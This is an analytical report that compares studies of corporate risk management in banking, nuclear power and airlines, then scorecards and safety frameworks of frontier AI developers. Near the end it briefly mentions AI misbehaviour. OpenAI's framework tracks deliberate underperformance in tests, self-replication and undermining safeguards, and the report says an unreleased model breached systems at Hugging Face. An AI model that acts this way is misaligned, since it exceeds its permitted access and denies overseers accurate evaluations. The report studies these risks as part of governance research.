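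The largest of these studies, *The Characteristics of Firms that Hire Chief Risk Officers* (Pagach and Warr, 2008), covers 138 appointments from 1992 to 2005. It uses a hazard model, which estimates how a company's traits affect its chance of making a first appointment in each year until it makes one. A 10% rise in the study's measure of size raised that chance by 22.6%, and a 10% rise in debt relative to assets raised it by 7.1%. The effect of size is smaller than it looks because the measure is the logarithm of market value. If market value is counted in millions of dollars, a 10% rise in the logarithm takes a company from $1 billion to about $2 billion.

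Size has predicted appointments more consistently than debt has. It still did so when Pagach and Warr left out banks and utilities, whose regulators might have been pressing for appointments. In the version published in 2011, size remained a strong predictor, but debt is not among the significant traits that Merriman's *Pagach and Warr Synopsis* lists for the main model. The main reason to doubt that size itself causes appointments is that large companies differ from small ones in many other ways, including how closely investors and the press watch them. Large companies may also be more likely to announce the appointments they make.

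### Whether powerful risk officers reduce risk

A company can appoint a risk officer and then ignore that person. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, therefore measured the officer's standing. For 72 large American banking groups, they collected six facts for each year from 1994 to 2009:

- whether the group had a chief risk officer
- whether the officer was an executive
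- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined these six facts into an index, with weights calculated from how the facts vary together. They compared the index with each bank's tail risk, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

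Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. Over the longer period, when a bank's index rose, its tail risk tended to be lower the next year. In a 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli used 74 banks and a slightly different measure of tail risk. The effect there was large, as a rise of one standard deviation in the index went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk.

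The index also shows why researchers need to consider more than whether a position exists. In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. Yet in 2009 only 43.5% of them had that officer among their five best-paid people.

The main reason to doubt that the relationship is causal is that a bank that becomes more cautious may promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets at the same time. The promotion would then look effective even if it did nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not entirely explain their findings, but they also wrote that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

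The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a stronger test. It required listed American banking groups with more than $10 billion in assets to set up a board risk committee, and rules under it also covered risk officers. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared banks above and below the threshold. They also compared banks that already had such arrangements with banks that adopted them because of the law. They found no evidence that the requirement reduced risk.

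This is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's findings, since a bank that sets up a committee only because it must may give it little power. But it makes it less likely that the structure works by itself, whoever adopts it. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) argue that we shouldn't expect these committees to lower risk. A bank that measures its risks better may reasonably decide to take more of them, so a committee can be useful without making the bank safer. Shareholders might be happy with that, but it would be less welcome at a company whose mistakes mostly harm other people.

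The closest parallel in banking to an AI developer's risk tolerance is risk appetite, the amount of risk a board says it will accept. *Risk governance* studied American banking groups after regulators raised their standards and found that groups that adopted risk-appetite practices performed significantly better. Here too, the reason may be that better-run banks adopted the practices more readily.

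### Banks that repeated their losses

Banks should have learned from Russia's default in 1998, when Citigroup and Chase Manhattan lost about half their market value within two months, according to NBER's *Bank Performance in 1998 Explains Performance during the Recent Crisis*. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2012), in *This Time Is the Same*, compared American banks' share performance in that crisis and the one that began in 2007. Banks that did worse in the first also did worse in the second, and a bank's record in 1998 was as important a predictor as its debt just before the later crisis. The pattern held whether or not a bank had the same chief executive in both crises.

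Ellul and Yerramilli's data suggest that the worst-hit banks did not reform much. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management from 1999 to 2009. Nearly all banks strengthened it after 1999, but the worst-hit banks did not strengthen it more than the others.

Ellul and Yerramilli consider a lasting risk culture or business model a likely explanation for this, but neither study measured what bankers believed or how they treated bad news. The banks that did badly in both crises tended to rely on short-term funding, carry more debt and grow faster. A bank that keeps the same funding and customers for a decade can remain vulnerable to the same kind of shock, whatever its staff think about risk. The comparison also leaves out banks that did not survive until the second crisis.

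### Owners, profits and accidents

After many American states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same period at reactors that utilities kept. For example, if yearly incidents fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be two fewer incidents a year.

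Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also generated more electricity. A plausible reason is that a reactor closed by a fault earns nothing, so an owner paid at market prices has a strong incentive to prevent faults. However, utilities and states did not choose the reactors at random, and buyers may have preferred those with the most room for improvement. The sales also changed both the owner and how electricity was priced, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

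Any study of nuclear safety must also consider who records the incidents. Bizet (2017) found that closer local monitoring of French nuclear stations made managers follow the reporting guidelines more carefully but did not make them take more care over safety. A station can therefore appear to become more dangerous when its reporting improves.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines, especially the smaller ones, had more accidents and incidents. An airline short of cash might cut maintenance or training. But bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, and accidents also lower profits by adding expenses and driving passengers away.

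Later work by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University complicates this. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes an analysis of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. For every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. The risk would then be highest close to the target, where a small saving could decide whether managers reach it. Cyert and March's theory suggested that a lab would shorten its tests when it fell behind, but Madsen's result suggests that the temptation may be greatest when a launch date or sales target is just within reach.

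Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied workplace injuries after investment firms bought listed American companies and took them off the stock market. Injury rates fell by 11% to 15%, according to Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. The fall lasted, although critics of such buyouts expect the new owners to cut spending on safety. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues found no such fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. They linked the improvement to relief from the stock market's pressure for short-term results.

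Investment firms choose what to buy, so they may pick companies whose safety was about to improve anyway. Workers who fear for their jobs may also report fewer of their injuries. Cohn and colleagues have some evidence against this second explanation. Federal safety inspectors found fewer violations after buyouts, and injuries did not fall more where the new owners cut more jobs.

### What carries over to AI developers

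The finding on size is the most likely to carry over to AI developers. Larger companies adopt more formal risk management, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that this increase slows as banks grow, much as Blau's theory predicts. Large AI developers should therefore have more specialist risk staff and written procedures than small ones. However, in their 2008 draft, Pagach and Warr found that companies that spent more on research, or whose market value was high relative to their book value, were less likely to appoint a risk officer. Frontier labs fit both descriptions, so they may have less formal risk management than their size suggests. None of these studies shows that being large makes a company safer.

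The evidence on product mix is mixed. Banks with larger derivatives-trading operations and more income outside traditional banking had stronger risk management, which fits the idea that companies respond to the hazards they create. But Pagach and Warr found no significant link between how many business segments a company had and whether it appointed a risk officer, and among financial firms the link was negative. This is somewhat at odds with the prediction that developers with many products will have joint review boards, although a risk officer is different from a review board.

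The findings on funding are harder to apply to AI developers. The result on debt was already weak, and frontier labs have relied heavily on selling shares. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing resemble debt because it must pay whether or not its products sell, but a computing supplier may care less than a bank about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The airline studies suggest watching small developers with weak finances and, if Madsen is right, any developer close to an important target.

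Cohn and colleagues studied companies that left the stock market, so their findings may not mean that Anthropic's move to the market will weaken its risk process. Anthropic's public shareholders also have too few votes to demand quick results.

The evidence on governance favors measuring who holds power rather than counting committees. An independent board seems to help most when the chief executive does not chair it, and the American law requiring risk committees had no visible effect on risk. Researchers could build something like Ellul and Yerramilli's index for AI developers by recording whether the head of safety is an executive, how that person's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how often the board's safety committee meets. Listed American companies must disclose the pay of their five best-paid executives, so researchers can now do part of this for Anthropic. At Google or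 Microsoft, the head of AI safety could be very influential within the lab and still rank far below the parent company's five best-paid executives.

Research culture has the least support because none of these studies measured it. But the repeated losses at banks suggest that something about a company can outlast both a crisis and its chief executive, as Stinchcombe might have expected. If the same is true of AI developers, a new safety chief or a public apology would be weak evidence of change.

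### Missing inspectors, records and measures

Every industry in these studies had outside inspectors with legal powers, such as the power to shut a reactor or ground an aircraft. The traits of owners and managers therefore affected safety only within limits that regulators enforced. If Hausman is right that private owners ran reactors more safely, they did so under this kind of regulation. A profit-seeking AI developer faces much weaker outside control and has different private incentives. A faulty reactor usually stops earning money, but a developer can keep selling subscriptions to a model that helps someone make a weapon.

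Banking also had a measure of risk that anyone could calculate daily from share prices. This works because shareholders bear much of a bank's losses. An AI developer's share price would reflect the chance of lawsuits and lost customers, but little of the harm that a catastrophe would do to people who own no shares. A developer inside Alphabet or SpaceX doesn't have its own share price.

Accident records for AI are only beginning to accumulate. The incident reports that California now requires come from the companies themselves, so Bizet's finding applies to them too. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in a year and detects 90% of them, while another has 30 and detects 40%. If both report everything they detect, the first will report 18 incidents and the second 12, so the safer company will appear to have 50% more incidents.

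## Studies that score companies against each other

There are too few recorded AI accidents to repeat the bank and airline studies, so researchers compare AI developers by scoring what they publish and do. A high score means that a company's risk process is close to what the scorers consider good, but it doesn't show that the process prevents harm. Three of these comparisons cover enough frontier developers to be worth checking against the five traits, although none was designed to test them.

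### What the scorers read

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specializes in risk management, scores the text of frontier safety frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI released ratings in July 2025 on 65 criteria, each scored from 0% if the framework does not mention it to 100% if the treatment is exemplary. SaferAI's later and fuller assessment covers the 12 companies that had kept their promise at Seoul to publish a framework. They include G42 (an AI company in Abu Dhabi), Naver (a South Korean internet company) and Magic (an American start-up that builds coding models).

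SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and gave equal weight to four categories: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. It scored firm commitments ("we will") higher than hedged ones ("we may consider"). The median score was 18%, with Anthropic at 34%, OpenAI at 33% and Cohere at 8%. Even a company that matched the best performer on every criterion would score only 54%.

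The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. Its 37 indicators, grouped into six domains, cover topics such as the tests a company has run, its whistleblowing policy and its military work. The index uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each domain and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. None of the nine companies scored above a C+.

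In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether 16 companies had kept promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point wherever they found public evidence from the company itself. The average score was 53%. Their evidence stops on December 31, 2024, before most companies had published a framework and a year before California's law took effect, so the scores are out of date. They are still useful because they include large companies, such as Apple and IBM, that the other two studies leave out.

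The table gives the scores of every company that SaferAI or the institute assessed. A dash means the study did not cover the company.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk identification | SaferAI, risk governance | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Wang and colleagues, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 49% | 2.66 (C+) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 35% | 2.28 (C) | 83% |
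| G42 | 24% | 17% | 38% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 15% | 1.32 (D+) | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 12% | 2.01 (C) | 77% (Google) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% | – | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 21% | – | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 16% | 0.65 (F) | – |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% | – | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 10% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 7% | – | 43% |
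| Z.ai | – | – | – | 0.88 (D-) | – |
| Alibaba | – | – | – | 0.87 (D-) | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | 0.47 (F) | – |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) | – |

The studies rank the companies similarly. For the eight companies that both SaferAI and Wang and colleagues scored, the rank correlation is about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. The studies agree partly because the scorers read many of the same documents, and because the institute grades frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI.

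The order at the top is also stable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the first three places in the institute's index in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Among the seven companies in both July editions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 2.27 points to 2.19. If imitation and law are making risk processes more alike, as DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts, the effect did not appear in these grades within a year.

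### Size does not order the scores

The following averages are not SaferAI's own. They are simple means of its overall scores, with the companies sorted by size and ownership:

- Anthropic and OpenAI, which are medium-sized, average 33.5%.
- Six companies that are, or belong to, large listed groups (Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA) average 17.2%.
- Magic and Cohere, which are small, average 9.5%.

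This leaves out G42, which has close ties to the government of Abu Dhabi, and xAI, which was still private when it published the framework that SaferAI scored. Putting xAI with the large groups would lower their average only to 17.0%.

The large groups score well below two much smaller companies, which suggests that size does not drive the scores. The older data show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues placed Anthropic second of 16, although it still had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only in July 2024 and so had less than six months to show results. In the institute's index, Z.ai and Alibaba have almost the same score, although Alibaba is far larger.

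Size may still matter among small companies. Cohere and Magic make their money by selling AI models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but a start-up with a few hundred staff may not have anyone to spare for writing a long framework. Blau's theory suggests that scores should rise quickly with size at first and then level off. It doesn't explain why they fall by 16 points between the medium-sized companies and the giants, so something else must be lowering the giants' scores or raising those of the medium-sized companies.

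SaferAI scores companies on whether they have an executive responsible for risk, which researchers also looked for in banks. This criterion is directly relevant to the prediction that large organizations have more specialist roles. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving decisions to train or deploy models. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25%. The other eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA, scored 0%.

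That is weak evidence against the prediction, because a conglomerate like Amazon could have many risk officers who don't appear in a short document about frontier models. Microsoft earned the highest score for internal audit, 50%, mostly because its framework mentions that the company's ordinary corporate procedures apply. Other large companies may have similar procedures but not have thought to mention them.

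### Large companies with opposite strengths

Very large companies also differ from one another in ways their overall scores don't show. Using simple means of SaferAI's figures, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA have an overall average of 17.3%, fairly close to the 20.5% for Meta and Google DeepMind. The first group scores higher on risk governance (23% versus 13.5%), while the second scores higher on risk identification (22.5% versus 10.7%) and risk analysis (24% versus 13.3%).

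Product mix is one possible explanation. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA sell cloud services, software and chips to other businesses, whose purchasing departments want to know who is accountable and how secure the products are. The pattern therefore fits Pfeffer and Salancik's theory. Nearly three pages of Amazon's framework cover security, including the encryption standards the company uses, and Amazon scored highest of the 12 companies (74%) on measures that protect a model from theft. Meta, which has let the public download many of its models, scored 10% on the same criterion.

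Research culture would also explain the pattern. Google DeepMind and Meta have long had large AI research laboratories, and people who build frontier models may find it easier to think through how these models could cause a catastrophe. SaferAI offers a third possible explanation: companies can borrow governance practices from banking or aviation, but nobody has yet developed good methods for analyzing the risks of frontier AI. A company with an experienced compliance department would then score well on governance.

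Five companies are too few to settle this. There are ten ways to pick three companies out of five, so any trio named in advance has a one in ten chance of taking the top three places on governance by luck. Nobody proposed this trio until the scores were known, so the pattern is little more than a good hypothesis for a study of companies' testing and review.

### Open weights and nationality

The institute's index has the clearest result on product mix. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which release many or most of their models as open weights, average 0.64 points. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which keep their best models closed, average 2.32. All four open-weight developers received an F for risk assessment, where reviewers consider tests that companies have carried out and ignore promises.

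These grades are the strongest evidence so far against the prediction, drawn from Perrow's theory, that open-weight models would get the strictest review. In their defense, the companies that release these models may expect to find fewer dangerous abilities, since their models tend to trail the best closed ones, and they may run tests that they don't publish. But when a developer keeps its tests private, outsiders have to trust that it tested the model well enough before a release it can't undo.

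Open weights overlap with nationality, since three of the four companies are Chinese. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and nine had one by launch. These figures are hard to interpret without the same count for American and European developers. Companies that release dozens of minor variants will also have a low percentage even if they test every important model.

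Mistral is the only one of the four that helps separate the two traits. It is French, signed the EU Code of Practice and has the lowest score in the index, which suggests that open weights matter, or something that goes with them, such as a small company's tight budget. Alibaba is very large and scored only slightly higher, so budgets are unlikely to fully explain the low scores. The institute thinks the Chinese companies' scores largely reflect Chinese regulation. If so, their nationality may be raising their scores, and their own risk processes may be weaker than those scores suggest.

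*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. This is consistent with the earlier findings, although the newer tracker measures something different. Poor behavior could come from light testing before release or from weaker training, and the tracker's results don't show which.

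### Forum members and early signatories

Wang and colleagues found two features associated with high scores. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September.

Forum members took all six of the top places, which is very unlikely to be luck because there are 8,008 ways to choose six companies from 16. Membership is not one of the five traits, and it could be a cause of good practice or a consequence. The Forum publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help companies keep such commitments. But Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in the same month that they signed, so they must already have been interested in the subject. Both explanations also fit the difference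 in scores within the Forum, where the four founders averaged 78.3% and the two companies that joined in May 2024, Amazon and Meta, scored 66.7% each.

Membership also raises a company's score directly, because Wang and colleagues gave a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and most companies that got it did so through the Forum. One point out of 30 is 3.3 percentage points, a small part of a gap of almost 34.

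A larger part may come from what the companies sell. Several non-members, such as Palantir and Salesforce, mainly build products on AI models, and Wang and colleagues accept that some commitments, such as securing a model's weights, make little sense for companies that largely do not develop models. Elsewhere, product mix raised scores. Four of the 30 indicators concern marking AI-made images and sound, and companies whose models produce neither received those points automatically. A text-only company with 15 of 30 points would drop from 50% to 42% without these four indicators.

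The two findings overlap almost entirely, because six of the seven first signatories are the Forum's six members. The seventh, a chatbot start-up called Inflection, scored 36.7%, much like the companies that signed later and never joined the Forum. This suggests that early signing doesn't help predict a company's score once Forum membership is known, but the evidence is a single company, and Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

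### Traits that pick out the same companies

The same difficulty affects the most prominent result in SaferAI's table, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI score far above every other company except G42. Twelve companies form 66 possible pairs, so if scores had nothing to do with traits, a pair named in advance would take the top two places 1.5% of the time. That is good evidence that the two companies have something in common that matters. But they share many traits, as the next table shows (the averages are again simple means, not SaferAI's own), so the result doesn't identify which of them matter.

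| Trait | Companies among SaferAI's 12 | Average with the trait | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders preoccupied with the dangers of AI | Anthropic, OpenAI | 33.5% | 16.2% |
| Public benefit corporation today | Anthropic, OpenAI | 33.5% | 16.2% |
| Medium size | Anthropic, OpenAI | 33.5% | 16.2% |
| Depends on selling its own models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere, Magic | 21.5% | 17.9% |

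A statistical model cannot divide the credit. Suppose a researcher fits this equation to the 12 scores:

score = 16.2 + a × (safety-minded founding) + b × (public benefit form)

Founding and legal form are each coded as 1 if a company has the trait and 0 if it does not. Anthropic and OpenAI have both traits and the other companies have neither, so the data determine only the sum of the two effects, which is 17.3 points. Founding could account for all 17.3 points and legal form for none, or the reverse. Founding could also add 30 points while legal form subtracts 12.7. These splits all fit the data equally well. Better scoring would not separate the two effects, because that requires companies with only one of the traits.

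Dependence on selling models can be separated from the leaders' other traits because Cohere and Magic share it but score close to the bottom. It therefore does little by itself, though it might still matter in combination with size, or for companies whose models are capable enough to attract attention.

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, six months after it published the framework that SaferAI scored, so its new legal form cannot explain the framework. Control by the nonprofit, which was already in place, might explain it. The two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also not really independent cases, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If they count as one lineage among 11, the probability that it would rank first by chance is one in 11, or 9%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

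Google DeepMind is the most useful company for separating the effects of founding culture and legal form, because it began as a research laboratory but is a subsidiary of an ordinary listed company. The institute gave it 2.01, not far behind OpenAI, which suggests that a research culture can achieve much of the same effect without a special legal form. SaferAI gave it 20%, level with Meta, which suggests the opposite. The answer depends on whether one trusts the institute's broad judgment of a company's conduct or SaferAI's close reading of its framework.

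The scores also depend partly on a company's form of governance. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% on one criterion for having its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI 90% on another for its board's safety committee. The institute has an indicator called "Company Structure & Mandate". A correlation between unusual governance and high scores would therefore partly reflect the scoring criteria.

When SaferAI's governance heading is left out, OpenAI averages 32.7% on the other three headings and Anthropic 29.3%, with Meta and Google DeepMind next at 23.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic swap places but still lead, so their lead does not come only from counting governance in the score. The institute's grades give less support to the idea that governance form matters for risk processes. Anthropic received a B for governance, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-, but all three received a C+ for risk assessment, so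 reviewers thought the companies tested their models about equally well despite large differences in who controls them.

Companies' traits can also change after a study scores them. Anthropic was private during all three studies and went public afterwards, so a researcher who matched today's ownership to these scores would credit a listed company with a process that a private one designed. Changes in the law can mislead researchers too. Most of the documents SaferAI read date from before California's law took effect in January 2026, while the institute's evidence runs five months past that date. Legal duties therefore probably explain more of the institute's grades than of SaferAI's.

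### What earns a high score

G42's third place should not count as evidence about any trait, because SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The framework does well on the things SaferAI looks for, scoring 90% for a formal risk committee and 90% for yearly external audits. Without the governance heading, G42 falls from third to fifth. A company that takes advice from risk specialists may well produce a better document, so the high scores need not be favoritism. But they would then reflect the advice, and any of the other 11 companies might well have gained as much from the same help.

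The gap between documents and practice is more serious, because it affects every company. The institute could find no meaningful safety team at xAI, but SaferAI gave the company 50% for risk culture, the same as Anthropic, partly because xAI's framework says that it may survey employees about where AI is heading. xAI also promised to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its tests. The institute found that Meta had a reasonable written policy on whistleblowing but undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism. Both cases fit Meyer and Rowan's argument that an organization's formal policies can be disconnected from what it does.

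Errors in the other direction are harder to spot. A company with careful internal procedures and a cautious legal department may publish little and score badly. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of their 16 companies nothing for the security of model weights, but a company has good reasons not to describe its defenses in public. (They report the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. The lower figure must be the right one, since the five remaining companies could not have reached the higher one without at least one perfect score, and none had one.)

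Any of the five traits may affect how much a company publishes without affecting what it does. Large companies tend to publish more, which is partly why SaferAI stopped counting research papers and model documentation after its first round in 2024. That change makes its rounds hard to compare. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but it is unclear how much of the drop came from changes at the companies and how much from SaferAI counting fewer kinds of documents.

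Whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends on what the scorers count. SaferAI puts Meta ahead by one point, while the institute puts Google DeepMind ahead by 0.69 and another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, puts it ahead by 20% to 5%. SaferAI attributes Meta's lead to its framework, which sets out explicit scenarios of harm and commits the company to monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards give credit for safety research and published test results, where Google DeepMind is stronger. Both approaches are reasonable. SaferAI's is more useful to a regulator who wants to hold a company to its commitments, while the institute's is probably more useful for predicting what the company will do.

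Percentages from different scorecards are not comparable. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge graded companies' safety policies against practices the British government had recommended, and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. At the time, Anthropic was the only company with a published policy on scaling up capabilities responsibly. SaferAI later gave the same two companies 34% and 18%. Their policies had not got worse, but SaferAI compares them with the practice of industries that have decades of experience, which is a much harder standard to meet.

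Personal judgment adds noise to these scores. Two members of Wang's team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. Two people awarding points at random, at the average rate of about 53%, would have agreed half the time, so the scorers reached only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance before they discussed their disagreements. Wang's team and SaferAI have both published their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

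The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. If reviewers typically differed by half a grade point and their errors were independent, the gap between two companies would have to exceed about 0.5 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is larger than that, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is only 0.27. The required gap may be smaller, because the same seven people graded every company and a harsh reviewer lowers all the grades together. Letter grades make small differences look larger. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026 because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28.

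Some of the institute's indicators also reflect its own opinions about AI. A company can gain credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence or for supporting safety regulation. These positions may be good evidence of a company's attitude, but they are not part of how it sets thresholds, tests models or decides on release. These indicators also favor companies whose founders already shared the institute's worries, which would make research culture look like a better predictor of risk processes than it is.

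An independent measure of results would reduce most of these problems. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. Comparing this index with SaferAI's scores would show whether companies with better frameworks release models that are harder to misuse. Even a close match would leave some doubt, because a company where nobody has the authority to stop a release can still train a model to refuse reliably.

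## How companies' documents set risk thresholds

The main choice in a framework is what the company measures to decide that a model needs more than ordinary safeguards, and an overall score doesn't show that choice. Most companies look at what the model can do. Meta starts from possible catastrophes and asks whether the model would enable one. xAI and Magic rely heavily on test scores, while NVIDIA and Cohere pay more attention to how customers will use a model.

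METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 on nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, a testing schedule, accountability, and a process for updates. All 12 include deployment safeguards, accountability and a process for updates, but only nine include capability thresholds. The three companies whose frameworks lack them (Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere) have all signed the Seoul commitments, which call for such thresholds.

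The table lists the risks each company covers and the elements METR did not find. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The risks listed for Anthropic come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. All other entries are METR's reading of the companies' 2025 frameworks, which Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised.

| Company | Risks covered | Elements METR did not find |
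|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | None |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | None |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; hacking; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | None |
| Meta | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | None |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; hacking; advanced autonomy | None |
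| G42 | Biological weapons; hacking | None |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; hacking; automated AI research | Halting development |
| Magic | Hacking; automated AI research; self-replication; biological weapons | Halting deployment; drawing out abilities |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Halting development; drawing out abilities; testing schedule |
| Naver | Misuse, including biochemical weapons; loss of control | Thresholds; weight security; halting development; drawing out abilities |
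| NVIDIA | Hacking; CBRN weapons; persuasion; unlawful discrimination | Thresholds; halting deployment; drawing out abilities; testing schedule |
| Cohere | Malware; child sexual exploitation; discriminatory outputs; insecure code | Thresholds; halting deployment; halting development; drawing out abilities; testing schedule |

The six companies with all nine elements are two public benefit corporations, two very large companies with ordinary shareholders, a subsidiary of a third very large company, and a company close to the government of Abu Dhabi. Neither size nor form of governance distinguishes them from the other companies, partly because METR recorded only whether each element was present, and a company can include a weak version of all nine.

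### Thresholds on what a model can do

Of the companies' documents, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) most clearly links dangers to responses. OpenAI sets separate thresholds for a risk if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the harm to happen, and OpenAI must be able to measure the AI capability that could cause it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also not have been possible with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

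OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each of three risks. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development. Until OpenAI specifies the safeguards for "Critical", it must halt further development of any model that reaches that threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them.

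OpenAI treats five other abilities as "research categories", which don't have their own thresholds: acting for long periods without direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. These abilities can still affect how OpenAI responds to a model. For example, if a model is High in hacking and can also act alone for long periods, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

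OpenAI first used the Critical threshold in practice in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, describes the company's response. OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It had also isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which used computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the activity it monitored.

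In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

In practice, "halt further development" meant pausing some work, writing the missing safeguards and then resuming. That may be reasonable, since the rule required a halt only until the safeguards existed. But OpenAI decided which safeguards would be sufficient when it already had a very capable model waiting. The threshold also doesn't fully explain the pause, because OpenAI was responding at the same time to another unreleased model's breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety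 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework.

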